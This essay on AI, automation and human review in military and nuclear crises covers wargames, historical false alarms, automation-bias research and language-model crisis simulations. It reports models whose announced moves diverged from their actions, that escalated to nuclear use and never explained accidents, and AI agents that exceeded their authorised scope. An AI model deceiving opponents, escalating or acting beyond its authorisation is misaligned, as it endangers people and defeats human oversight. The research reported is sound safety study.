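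The teams with an exploit took more risks. In the second scenario, 21% of the teams with only the exploit and 11% of those with both the exploit and the vulnerability used nuclear weapons. No other team did. More than 80% of the teams with an exploit used it in that scenario, often as part of a plan to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces. Just over 30% of the teams that had no exploit included one in their plans anyway. Schneider and colleagues think overconfidence in a cyber attack was more dangerous than fear of one.

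The vulnerability did more harm to human control. Many teams responded by letting lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons or by automating the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful cyber attack on its NC3, and planned to tell the enemy about this order. Under that plan, a cyber attack that killed nobody could have started a nuclear war. Another team wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders" as a deterrent. These teams gave up control to protect their ability to retaliate, much as Eisenhower had.

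*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes crisis games from early 2023 that tested the effect of a rival's AI. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and CSIS randomly varied what they knew about the rival's use of AI. These differences had no observable effect on their strategy. This is some evidence against the idea that leaders will hurry as soon as they hear that a rival has automated.

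But these games can't show what a president would do with seven minutes left. The teams in Schneider and colleagues' study had about three hours for the two scenarios. They made one move in each and faced no live opponent, so Schelling's spiral of mutual fear couldn't develop. The states were fictional and equally matched, and only 16% of players reported nuclear expertise. The researchers also made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be.

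The groups were also small. If the four were about the same size, each had fewer than 30 teams, and 21% of one group was about six teams. The evidence on automation comes mainly from the teams' written plans, and players who design a dead hand in a game don't face its consequences. Their restraint might also disappear under real time pressure, but their willingness to automate is harder to dismiss because they had plenty of time to think when they chose it.

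### Where acting first pays

The United States gains little by launching nuclear missiles on warning, as long as its submarines would survive an attack and someone could still give them orders. China has a stronger reason to launch early because it has missiles in exposed silos and is less sure that its other forces would survive. Neither country would gain from a deliberate nuclear first strike unless the strike destroyed nearly all of the other's hidden weapons.

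The claim that waiting means losing is most convincing for conventional missile attacks on fixed bases. The aircraft there may be hard to replace, and a hypersonic weapon may leave only a few minutes to respond. Yet a strike on the launchers could at best prevent a second salvo, and those minutes might be better spent getting aircraft into the air.

Speed helps in missile defence and close air combat, but the enemy has usually already fired or begun to fight in these cases, so the value of speed there is not a reason to start a war.

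A state can gain from a surprise cyberattack, especially if it may soon lose its access to the target's systems, but it seldom gains from retaliating in a hurry. The attacker may also overestimate the advantage, as many teams did in the wargames. That mistake would be most dangerous in an attack on nuclear command, because the victim may already have ordered its commanders, or programmed its machines, to launch if they lose contact.

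## What human review contributes under time pressure

Waiting for a person is worthwhile only if the person sometimes improves the decision. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report described its cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The description came from a chatbot and was wrong. Lillis and Cohen revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September 2026). People made every decision, but they found the mistake only shortly before the operation was due to begin.

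### A chatbot's mistake and a boarding party

The analyst who wrote the report worked at Special Operations Command and was using information about the ship's manifest from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. According to Ynetnews, which retold CNN's story, the analyst entered this information into a chatbot, which combined it with public sources and classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst was the first person who could have caught the error. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that nobody has said publicly whether the analyst had doubts.

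The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. This step may have damaged human review more than the original mistake did. Military readers tend to trust documents in that format because they expect an analyst to have weighed the evidence before writing one. They would probably have asked more questions about a pasted chatbot answer. Shanahan proposed disclosing the use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and such disclosure would have been useful here too.

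Many people could now object, but they all relied on the same claim about the cargo. If ten officers approve a plan because of one report, their agreement is no better evidence than the report. Aircraft were already in the air when officials rechecked the underlying intelligence, learned about the chatbot and called the operation off.

The officials who stopped it had the authority to cancel and, above all, enough time. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers about 28 kilometres an hour, and the Americans would have lost little by watching it for another day. The officers at the air base have four minutes. It would also help to know what prompted the late check. If procedure required it, the procedure worked, though dangerously late, but if someone just felt uneasy, the same mistake could get through next time.

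The story relies on anonymous sources. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four people told CNN the military moved to intercept the ship, but only two described armed personnel preparing to board and two described aircraft in the air. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted.

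The case also doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. One of CNN's sources said it wasn't the only AI error of this kind in the intelligence community. Officials said no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. TechRadar reports that the Pentagon said more than 1.3 million of its people used its GenAI.mil service within five months. With that many users, even a low rate of unnoticed errors could produce many of them.

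### Three nuclear false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers then contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that the sensors had detected nothing. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. The officers found the error by checking the source of the data that the computers had processed.

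On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when a satellite system indicated one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he said afterwards that he had thought the chances of a real attack were about even. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and not fully reliable. Ground radars later showed no missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the satellite's sensors.

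On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators correctly detected a rocket rising off the Norwegian coast, but its early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, though specialists disagree about how close he came to a real launch decision. Within minutes, officers could see that the rocket was flying away from Russia, and they also knew that relations with Washington were fairly good.

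In all three cases, people relied on information that the warning system lacked or did not use. In 1979 they used raw data from the stations, in 1983 an understanding of how a nuclear war might start, and in 1995 the political situation and a few more minutes of tracking.

Despite these successes, a person might miss the next false alarm. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have stopped a launch if he had passed the warning on. His reasoning would also have failed against a small attack meant to kill the Soviet leadership. An officer who expected such an attack could have believed the same warning of five missiles. Nobody can calculate a success rate from the record, because one failure might have ended in a nuclear war.

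### Patriot and Vincennes

People using automated systems have also approved disastrous shots. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the soldiers thought it was coming for them. They had about a minute to decide. The jet's identification signal wasn't working, and the battery was still waiting for communications equipment that would have given the soldiers other units' view of the airspace.

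Ten days later, a Patriot unit mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre, an officer ordered soldiers to ready the launchers, apparently without realising that in automatic mode they would then fire by themselves. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That training suits a massed missile attack, but in 2003 Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying, so a supposed missile was much more likely to be a friendly aircraft.

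The crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* made a different mistake on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system recorded the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but sailors had to interpret those readings, and some reported a descending fighter. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes further than these findings support when it says that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output.

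The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, slightly less than the officers at the air base had. The investigators thought crew members had unconsciously made the data fit the attack they expected.

Telling crews to be more sceptical of computers would have been good advice for the Patriot soldiers in Kuwait, who needed to doubt their machine, but bad advice for the *Vincennes* crew in the Persian Gulf, who needed to read theirs properly and believe it.

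### Experiments on people who receive machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to overlook a danger because no alarm has sounded. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated automation bias in a flight simulation in 1999. Students who watched the instruments without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events. Students whose aid failed to flag the same events responded correctly to 59%. Some also followed wrong instructions from the aid when reliable instruments contradicted them.

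Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) examined the question in a national security setting, testing 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples included only city dwellers. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or enemy, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Comparing the two answers shows whether someone gave up a correct judgement for bad advice or ignored correct advice.

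The people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to algorithms. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Responses also depended on the task's difficulty and on whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent. If the pattern holds in armed forces, a short introduction to chatbots could worsen an analyst's judgement before more experience improves it.

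Training for a fast battlefield could make soldiers more likely than the public to delegate too much, while practice with military technology could teach them its limits. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Of the 529 cadets they invited, 236 completed it. These cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education, and they judged better when to trust the algorithm.

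That is encouraging, but the researchers say they can't prove the cadets' training was the cause. The cadets volunteered in return for a tiny amount of course credit, and half of them finished within 12 minutes. They had not yet served as officers. They were not under fire, and no commander was waiting for an answer.

The closest recent evidence comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment in which time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent. But participants relied more on the AI when they were short of time, which appeared to make its mistakes more damaging. The AI also seemed to help, because time pressure reduced performance less when participants had its advice than when they worked alone. The researchers add that their method of simulating time pressure may have affected the result. Military officers would also have to consider that an enemy may have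 planted the image on their screen.

More accurate machines can make reviewers less attentive. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. In the air-base example, review by a perfect judge was worth only 1 when the alarm was right 99% of the time. If the officers grow complacent and catch only half of the machine's mistakes, their review is worth 0.5. With the loss L still at 20, waiting would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a strike during the review is below 2.5%.

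### When review is worth the wait

The air-base example, with its original odds and payoffs, can show which qualities of a reviewer matter most. Let a be the share of real alarms that the officer approves, and b the share of false alarms that the officer approves. Refusing every false alarm saves 0.05 × 100, or 5, compared with striking at once. Refusing every real alarm costs 0.95 × 10, or 9.5. The value of the review, before counting the danger of waiting, is therefore

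V = 5(1 − b) − 9.5(1 − a).

| What the officer does | Real alarms approved | False alarms approved | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges perfectly | 100% | 0% | 5 |
| Follows a second, independent radar | 95% | 0% | 4.5 |
| Runs out of time in half of cases and then approves | 100% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Runs out of time in half of cases and then refuses | 50% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
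| Sees only the machine's alarm and refuses half the time | 50% | 50% | −2.25 |

An officer who sees only the machine's alarm can't tell real alarms from false ones, and so approves both at the same rate (a = b). The formula then becomes −4.5(1 − a), which is never above zero. This officer does best by approving everything, and being more sceptical makes the results worse. The first requirement for human review is therefore information independent of the machine's alarm.

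That information doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the officers have a second radar that detects 95% of real salvos and never reports a false one. If it detects nothing, the probability that the attack is real falls from 95% to about 49%. With these payoffs, a strike makes sense only above 91%, so the officers should not strike. A reviewer with this radar is worth nine-tenths as much as a perfect judge. But if the decoys that fooled the first radar also fool the second, the review has slightly negative value.

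The officers in 1979 got independent information by contacting the stations, but readers of the report on the Chinese ship had none until someone went back to the source. A reviewer must also be able to use the information she has. Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight generally requires understanding a system's inputs, outputs, components and responses to change, because otherwise a person can't recognise a failure. The Patriot officer who readied the launchers had authority over the machine but apparently didn't know what it would do next.

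Reviewers also need enough time to use their information. Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines data and helps identify targets, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. Kahn and colleagues report that the corps needed 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000 support staff. A much smaller staff handling as many targets probably has less time to question each one, even though most of the earlier staff surely had other jobs.

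The default decision when time runs out can matter as much as the amount of time. In the table, an officer who finishes only half the reviews is worth 2.5 if the unfinished ones are approved and 0.25 if they are refused. Approval is the better default only because so many of the alarms are real. If fewer than 91% were real, refusal would be better. In a crisis nobody knows the true percentage, and an enemy may be trying to lower it with decoys.

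Knowledge and time don't help an officer who can't refuse, or who can only apply a standard someone else has set. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli program that helps find suspected combatants in Gaza, described human checks that lasted seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the program's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, more time for each check would have changed little unless reviewers could also demand better evidence.

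Even an officer with the authority to refuse may be afraid to use it. Suppose the second radar does not report an attack and she puts the chance of a real one at 49%. The state would want her to refuse. But if she expects even a slightly harsher punishment for wrongly refusing than for wrongly approving, approving is safer for her career, so she may make the wrong decision even with excellent information.

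Fear of blame may sometimes have the opposite effect. Kahn and colleagues mention research showing that people usually judge harmful inaction less severely than equally harmful action. This might make an officer more willing to hold fire, though probably less so if her inaction could leave a base destroyed and comrades dead. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log properly during the alarm. Another officer who heard about this might have decided it was safer to pass a doubtful warning up the chain of command.

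### People who escalate and software that saves time

Supporters of automation can reply that people start fights too. A person ordered the *Vincennes* to fire, and officers, not the chatbot, sent aircraft towards the Chinese ship. Many players in Schneider and colleagues' wargames chose to automate nuclear launch when they had hours to think. A hot-tempered or frightened commander may be more dangerous than software that stays within its limits.

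This is a good objection to letting one person start an attack alone, but a weaker one to requiring a person's approval. The formula above covers only an officer who can stop a strike the machine recommends. She can't add a mistaken strike, though she can wrongly block a justified one. If a person can also attack when the machine shows no threat, human errors add to the machine's. Requiring both to agree reduces mistaken attacks but increases the number of justified ones that are missed. That trade-off is much easier to accept for a strike on another country than for a gun that defends a ship.

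AI could also give people more time by sorting warnings sooner. If software shortened the early steps in Blair's timeline by three minutes, the president could have ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven. Software might have resolved some past false alarms faster than people did. In 1979, a program could have compared the warning screens with the stations' raw data, and in 1995 a simple database could have matched the rocket to Norway's notice.

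The 1983 false alarm would have been harder for software to sort. The satellite system's designers had not prepared it for that reflection of sunlight, and a program trained on earlier errors might not have recognized it either. A filter that dismisses false alarms can also dismiss a real attack, and the officers would then never see the warning. The software protects them better if it shows them the original data and where the sensors disagree, along with its conclusion.

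Commanders will not necessarily use the time AI saves for judgement. In the war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders within minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn and colleagues call such systems a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period, so at least some of the saved time went into striking more targets. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI had increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. A source quoted by Ynetnews said AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". If software delivers a warning three minutes earlier and commanders also set the deadline three minutes earlier, the person deciding has no extra time to think.

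## How AI systems behave when they face each other in a crisis

A hurried officer may add little to a machine's decision, but without the officer, the two states' machines would be responding directly to each other. There is no public record of military AI systems doing this in a real confrontation. The best evidence comes from the stock-market flash crash of 2010 and from simulations with commercial language models, the software behind chatbots.

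### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had AI models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had more nuclear weapons and the other had a much larger army. Payne loosely based this balance on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

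Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. Both players chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores Payne gave each option, which ranged from −95 to 1,000.

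| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions within 50 points of the opponent's action | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Actions within 50 points of the model's own announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which the model took an action scored as tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |

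Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These averages are hard to interpret because the scale is uneven. Only 80 points separate limited economic sanctions from all-out conventional war, while 100 separate a nuclear threat from a nuclear strike. The direction of the errors is more informative. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint, and Gemini too little.

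Some of the worst prediction errors came near the end of a game. In a game limited to 12 turns, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 and predicted that GPT-5.2 would go no further than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent might be using empty warnings to hide a real attack, but still predicted only another threat.

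The announcements were less reliable than they appear in the table, because a margin of 50 points is generous. A player that announced artillery fire across the border and then launched an all-out conventional war would count as having matched its announcement. Claude's announcements were most reliable when little was at stake, matching its actions 84% of the time when those actions scored below 200. When its actions scored between 200 and 500, a range that includes nuclear threats and limited nuclear strikes, 70% of them went further than announced. An opponent that had learned to trust Claude early in a game would therefore have been badly misled later.

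Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the models knew that the game would end after 12 to 20 turns and that whoever held more territory then would win. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one, and the average score of its actions rose from 78 to 200. Claude's average rose only from 187 to 198, and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180.

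GPT-5.2 justified one nuclear strike on the last turn by writing that there was "no future turn to recover". The deadlines limited how many moves a model had left but didn't shorten the time it had to compute each one. The deadline games therefore resemble the final round of a repeated game, in which the threat of later retaliation no longer restrains anyone. They are weaker evidence about decisions made under time pressure, such as those of the officers at the air base, who have four minutes to think.

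### How often the models used nuclear weapons or backed down

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, or 20 of 21. The exception was the game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. The 95% figure may be too high, because Payne counted every action that scored 450 or more, and two of the options above 450 are threats. A player that threatened to destroy cities without firing anything would count as having used nuclear weapons. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the same percentage for alerts, threats and similar signals, which both sides sent in 20 of the 21 games.

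Sixteen games reached strategic nuclear threats, and three reached all-out nuclear war. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once, on the fourth turn of a scenario about a feared first strike. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and a rule that simulated accidents raised both to all-out war.

The models hardly ever backed down. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of their choices. More often, a model acted less aggressively than it had the turn before. Opponents did this 25% of the time after a nuclear action of any kind, including alerts. They did it less often after tactical nuclear use, 18%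 of the time according to the paper's main text and 14% (four times in 28) according to its appendix.

The human teams in Schneider and colleagues' wargames used nuclear weapons far less often than the AI models in Payne's games. But the human teams made only one move in each scenario, while Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, which gave both players many more chances to escalate.

### What Payne's game rewarded

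Payne's rules explain some of this aggression. In each turn, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' aggression scores, and a large enough lead ended the game. A model that made a concession while its opponent advanced would automatically lose territory. Two models that both backed down would gain no more territory than two that fought at the same level.

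Payne's experiment can't show whether AI systems would wait if waiting benefited both sides, because its scoring, unlike the air-base example, gave neither side a reason to prefer that both wait.

Some of the instructions also came close to recommending nuclear war. In the first-strike scenario, the models were told that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". The instructions for a scenario about the survival of the government included the phrase "all options must be considered". Both scenarios had deadlines, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. Even so, GPT-5.2's change should worry anyone who plans to approve a model after testing it in only one kind of crisis.

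The games that models played against themselves are a poor basis for comparing them, because each model played itself only once and the scenarios differed. Claude's game, about a rising power, ended in seven turns, while GPT-5.2's, about alliances, lasted 40 and never went beyond nuclear signalling. The games between different models are very weak evidence about the advantage of acting first. The side that Payne designated as the aggressor won 10 of these 18 games, which he calls a modest first-mover advantage. But a fair coin would land heads at least 10 times in 18 tosses about 41% of the time, and both sides in the games moved simultaneously.

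Under the accident rule, every nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of turning into a more severe one, and 18 of the 21 games had at least one accident. This result mostly reflects the probabilities Payne picked, because at a 10% chance, 20 nuclear-level actions would produce at least one accident 88% of the time. A post on the LessWrong forum makes this point with a deliberately suspicious headline, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*. The headline is accurate, since two of the three all-out wars were accidental.

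These games also did not test whether the models would defer to humans, because the models had no human to wait for and received no order to stop. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. His results bear on what such a model might do, or advise, after people had given it the problem.

### Whether other tests found the same aggression

Earlier experiments had also found escalation. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models make decisions for fictional countries while another model described the consequences. According to Fujimoto and Benz, all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, but peaceful actions were more common than violent ones and nuclear use was rare. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted the design to more realistic conflicts and to legal and moral risks.

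Max Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted with small changes to the scenario. The comparison with people is especially useful because a model's aggressive answer may just reflect an aggressive scenario.

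In a much larger test in August 2026, AI models rarely recommended using nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight American and Chinese models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. The models recommended threatening nuclear use in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

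GPT-5.2 was tested in both this study and Payne's. The results differ partly because Payne reports the share of games with nuclear use, while Jensen and colleagues report the share of answers. A game of 16 turns involves about 31 or 32 choices. If each had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include it. The rest of the difference probably comes from the opponent, the scoring and the scenarios, since the models in Jensen and colleagues' test answered one question at a time and faced no opponent.

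Those answers also varied when a question was repeated. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asks only once wouldn't know that the next answer might be different.

The rate of nuclear threats and use also varied with the country a model was advising, averaging 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may follow real doctrine. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and a strategic strike was possible raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM,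 but had no significant effect on the other five models.

### Whether the aggression comes from the model or the game

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found that AI players showed restraint in a crisis game until one side was assigned a goal. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. The players wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. When they also set their own goals, they avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game became nuclear.

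League and Dawson suspect that the goal matters more than the model's disposition. They ran each version only a few times, and they can't tell whether their first games were calmer than Payne's because the models had no goals or because they could write their moves freely. To find out, they propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying these two features separately.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more weight on the models' training data. Public writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter rivals. Far less of it covers how to end a nuclear war early or accept defeat. Both explanations could be right, since an instruction to win may lead a model to use the coercive strategies in its training texts.

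Instructions can also make models more restrained. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that simple interventions reduced escalation in a 14-day wargame with 27 possible actions a day. The researchers tested only one small model without safety training, which they chose because they expected it to escalate often. They suggest that giving a model expert documents to consult, or training it further on suitable examples, might also help. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland and found that framing the problem in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation. Payne had called an earlier Claude "a calculating hawk", but Claude Opus 4.7 was the least escalatory model in this study.

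The models in these tests faced no real losses, such as losing a city or a war. Panda and Reddie argue that such games therefore provide evidence about language models but little evidence about how people would fight. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses repeated games to examine theories of international relations, doesn't claim that models directly mirror people or states either. Models may also repeat material from their training data. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier.

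A developer can probably make a military model calmer by rewording its goals, and can undo this just as easily. A foreign government that tests the public version of a model therefore learns little about how the military version would behave.

### When automated systems react to each other

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame in which human players acted out a conflict between countries with highly autonomous forces. The game varied how decisions were divided between people and machines. Players signalled resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to escalation that the players hadn't intended.

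This was one exploratory game about imagined technology, so it can't show how likely such escalation is. But the players used autonomy as a signal, which is a problem for human control even if the machines work perfectly. A state that automates its forces to look determined also gives its rival reason to expect it to act first. Wong and colleagues recommended running more wargames and evaluating whether new systems could cause escalation.

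The flash crash is a much better documented case of automated systems amplifying one another. According to a joint report by two American market regulators, a mutual fund's program began selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, at a pace based on the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Their trading increased the volume, so the program sold faster. The futures fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, until an automatic five-second trading pause interrupted the fall.

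Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues studied the trading records and concluded that the high-speed firms hadn't triggered the crash but had made it worse. American prosecutors later charged a London trader with contributing to it by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. A third party could similarly use false signals to set two military systems against each other.

Suppose each side's software answers a rise in the other's alert level with a rise 80% as large. A first rise of 1 leads to replies of 0.8 and then 0.64, and the exchange soon fades. If each reply is instead 10% larger than the rise before it, the twentieth reply is nearly seven times as large as the first rise. People who reply once a day would have almost three weeks to notice this, but machines that reply once a second would reach that level in 20 seconds. Software that sets alert levels could escalate in this way before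 anyone fired a weapon.

The comparison with war is imperfect. Exchanges cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades afterwards, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Trading firms that didn't understand what was happening could switch off their programs and lose little, while an air base that did the same during an alert might be destroyed. Trading programs also weren't designed to harm one another, so the spiral no longer affected them once they left the market. But some steps in war are slower, which may give people time to stop a spiral that software has started.

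### Whether present systems stay within their orders

The simulations assume that a system's owner authorised everything it does. This assumption looked weaker in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had gone beyond their authorised scope. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported similar behaviour in simulations. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

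These agents were not weapons, and an armed force would presumably restrict its systems more tightly. An agent can also exceed its scope without refusing an order to stop. But deference includes waiting for a human decision, which an agent fails to do when it acts without approval. The companies had strong commercial reasons to prevent these incidents and still failed, which is a reason to doubt that instructions alone would restrain a military system.

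A state would find it very hard to tell whether a rival's AI had attacked it by accident or on orders. Suppose American software breaks into a Chinese command network without authorisation. Chinese investigators might trace the break-in to the United States, but the traces would show what the software had done and not who had approved it. Evidence of approval would be in American instructions and records, which Washington would be reluctant to reveal because they would also expose how its cyber forces work. American officials might need days to find out whether the software had misread an order or someone had given it a bad one. If they had ordered the attack, they could still claim it was an accident.

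Similarly, when an accident made an action more severe in Payne's games, only the player responsible learned that it was unintended. The instructions prompted that player to consider telling its opponent in a public statement. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, and no model ever explained one to its opponent. Opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate, and some models tried to exploit the reputation for recklessness that an accident had given them.

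In the air-base example, a single accident could make a side much less confident that its rival's systems wait for people. Suppose the side is 75% sure that they wait, a little above the 70% it needs, and those systems then strike during a review. In the example, the chance of a strike is 10% from systems that wait and 60% from systems that act at once, so the side that was struck should now be only about 33% sure that its rival's systems wait.

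An apology would hardly help if a government that had automated its forces would apologise almost as often as one whose systems normally wait. If the first would apologise 80% of the time and the second 90%, an apology would raise the rival's estimate of the chance that it faces the second kind only from 33% to 36%. The rival would then have good reason to stop waiting, even if the strike was an accident.

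## What one state can do alone to make waiting safe

A state can protect human control of its own decisions without a rival's agreement or trust. In the air-base example, it can reduce L, the loss from a strike during the review, or raise V, the value the officers' judgement adds. It can also build weapons that can't attack until a person approves. A rival could exploit some of these measures, and most have drawbacks.

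### Spreading out and moving back

A state can reduce what it could lose by waiting if it disperses its forces. Suppose an air force spreads its aircraft over several airfields, so that a salvo destroys only 40% of what it would have destroyed at one base. L then falls from 20 to 8, which is low enough for the officers to take their four minutes without trusting the other side. Concrete shelters and spare runways have a similar effect, as does a secure ability to launch a second strike for nuclear forces.

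Dispersal costs money and can weaken central control. Ten small airfields need more guards, fuel trucks and radio links than one large base, and a commander who loses contact with headquarters must know what he may do without orders. A state can limit the loss of control by letting isolated commanders move and shelter their aircraft but not attack. It should also disperse in peacetime, because aircraft that scatter during a crisis may look as if they are preparing to strike.

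Distance between opposing autonomous units also makes waiting safer. A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes about 33 seconds to reach a drone boat 10 kilometres away, and about five and a half minutes to reach one 100 kilometres away. A state can keep its own boats back, but it can't stop a rival from following them. In disputed waters, keeping them back may also mean giving up the claim they were there to defend.

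A state can accept the loss of some uncrewed units. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. A state can also forbid its drones to shoot back, though few governments would give the same order to a ship with 300 sailors aboard. The state risks losing some equipment, but its drones can't start a war by returning fire.

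### Limits set in advance

Commanders can limit where an autonomous weapon operates, for how long, against what and with how much force. For example, they might let a patrol drone operate for two hours in a square of sea 20 kilometres across, attack one class of target and carry four missiles. The drone can then act without approval only within these limits. They also cap the damage from a mistake, since ten such drones can fire at most 40 missiles.

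Physical limits are the most dependable. An enemy can send a drone false navigation signals that make it leave its assigned square without detecting the error, but a drone loaded with four missiles can't fire a fifth.

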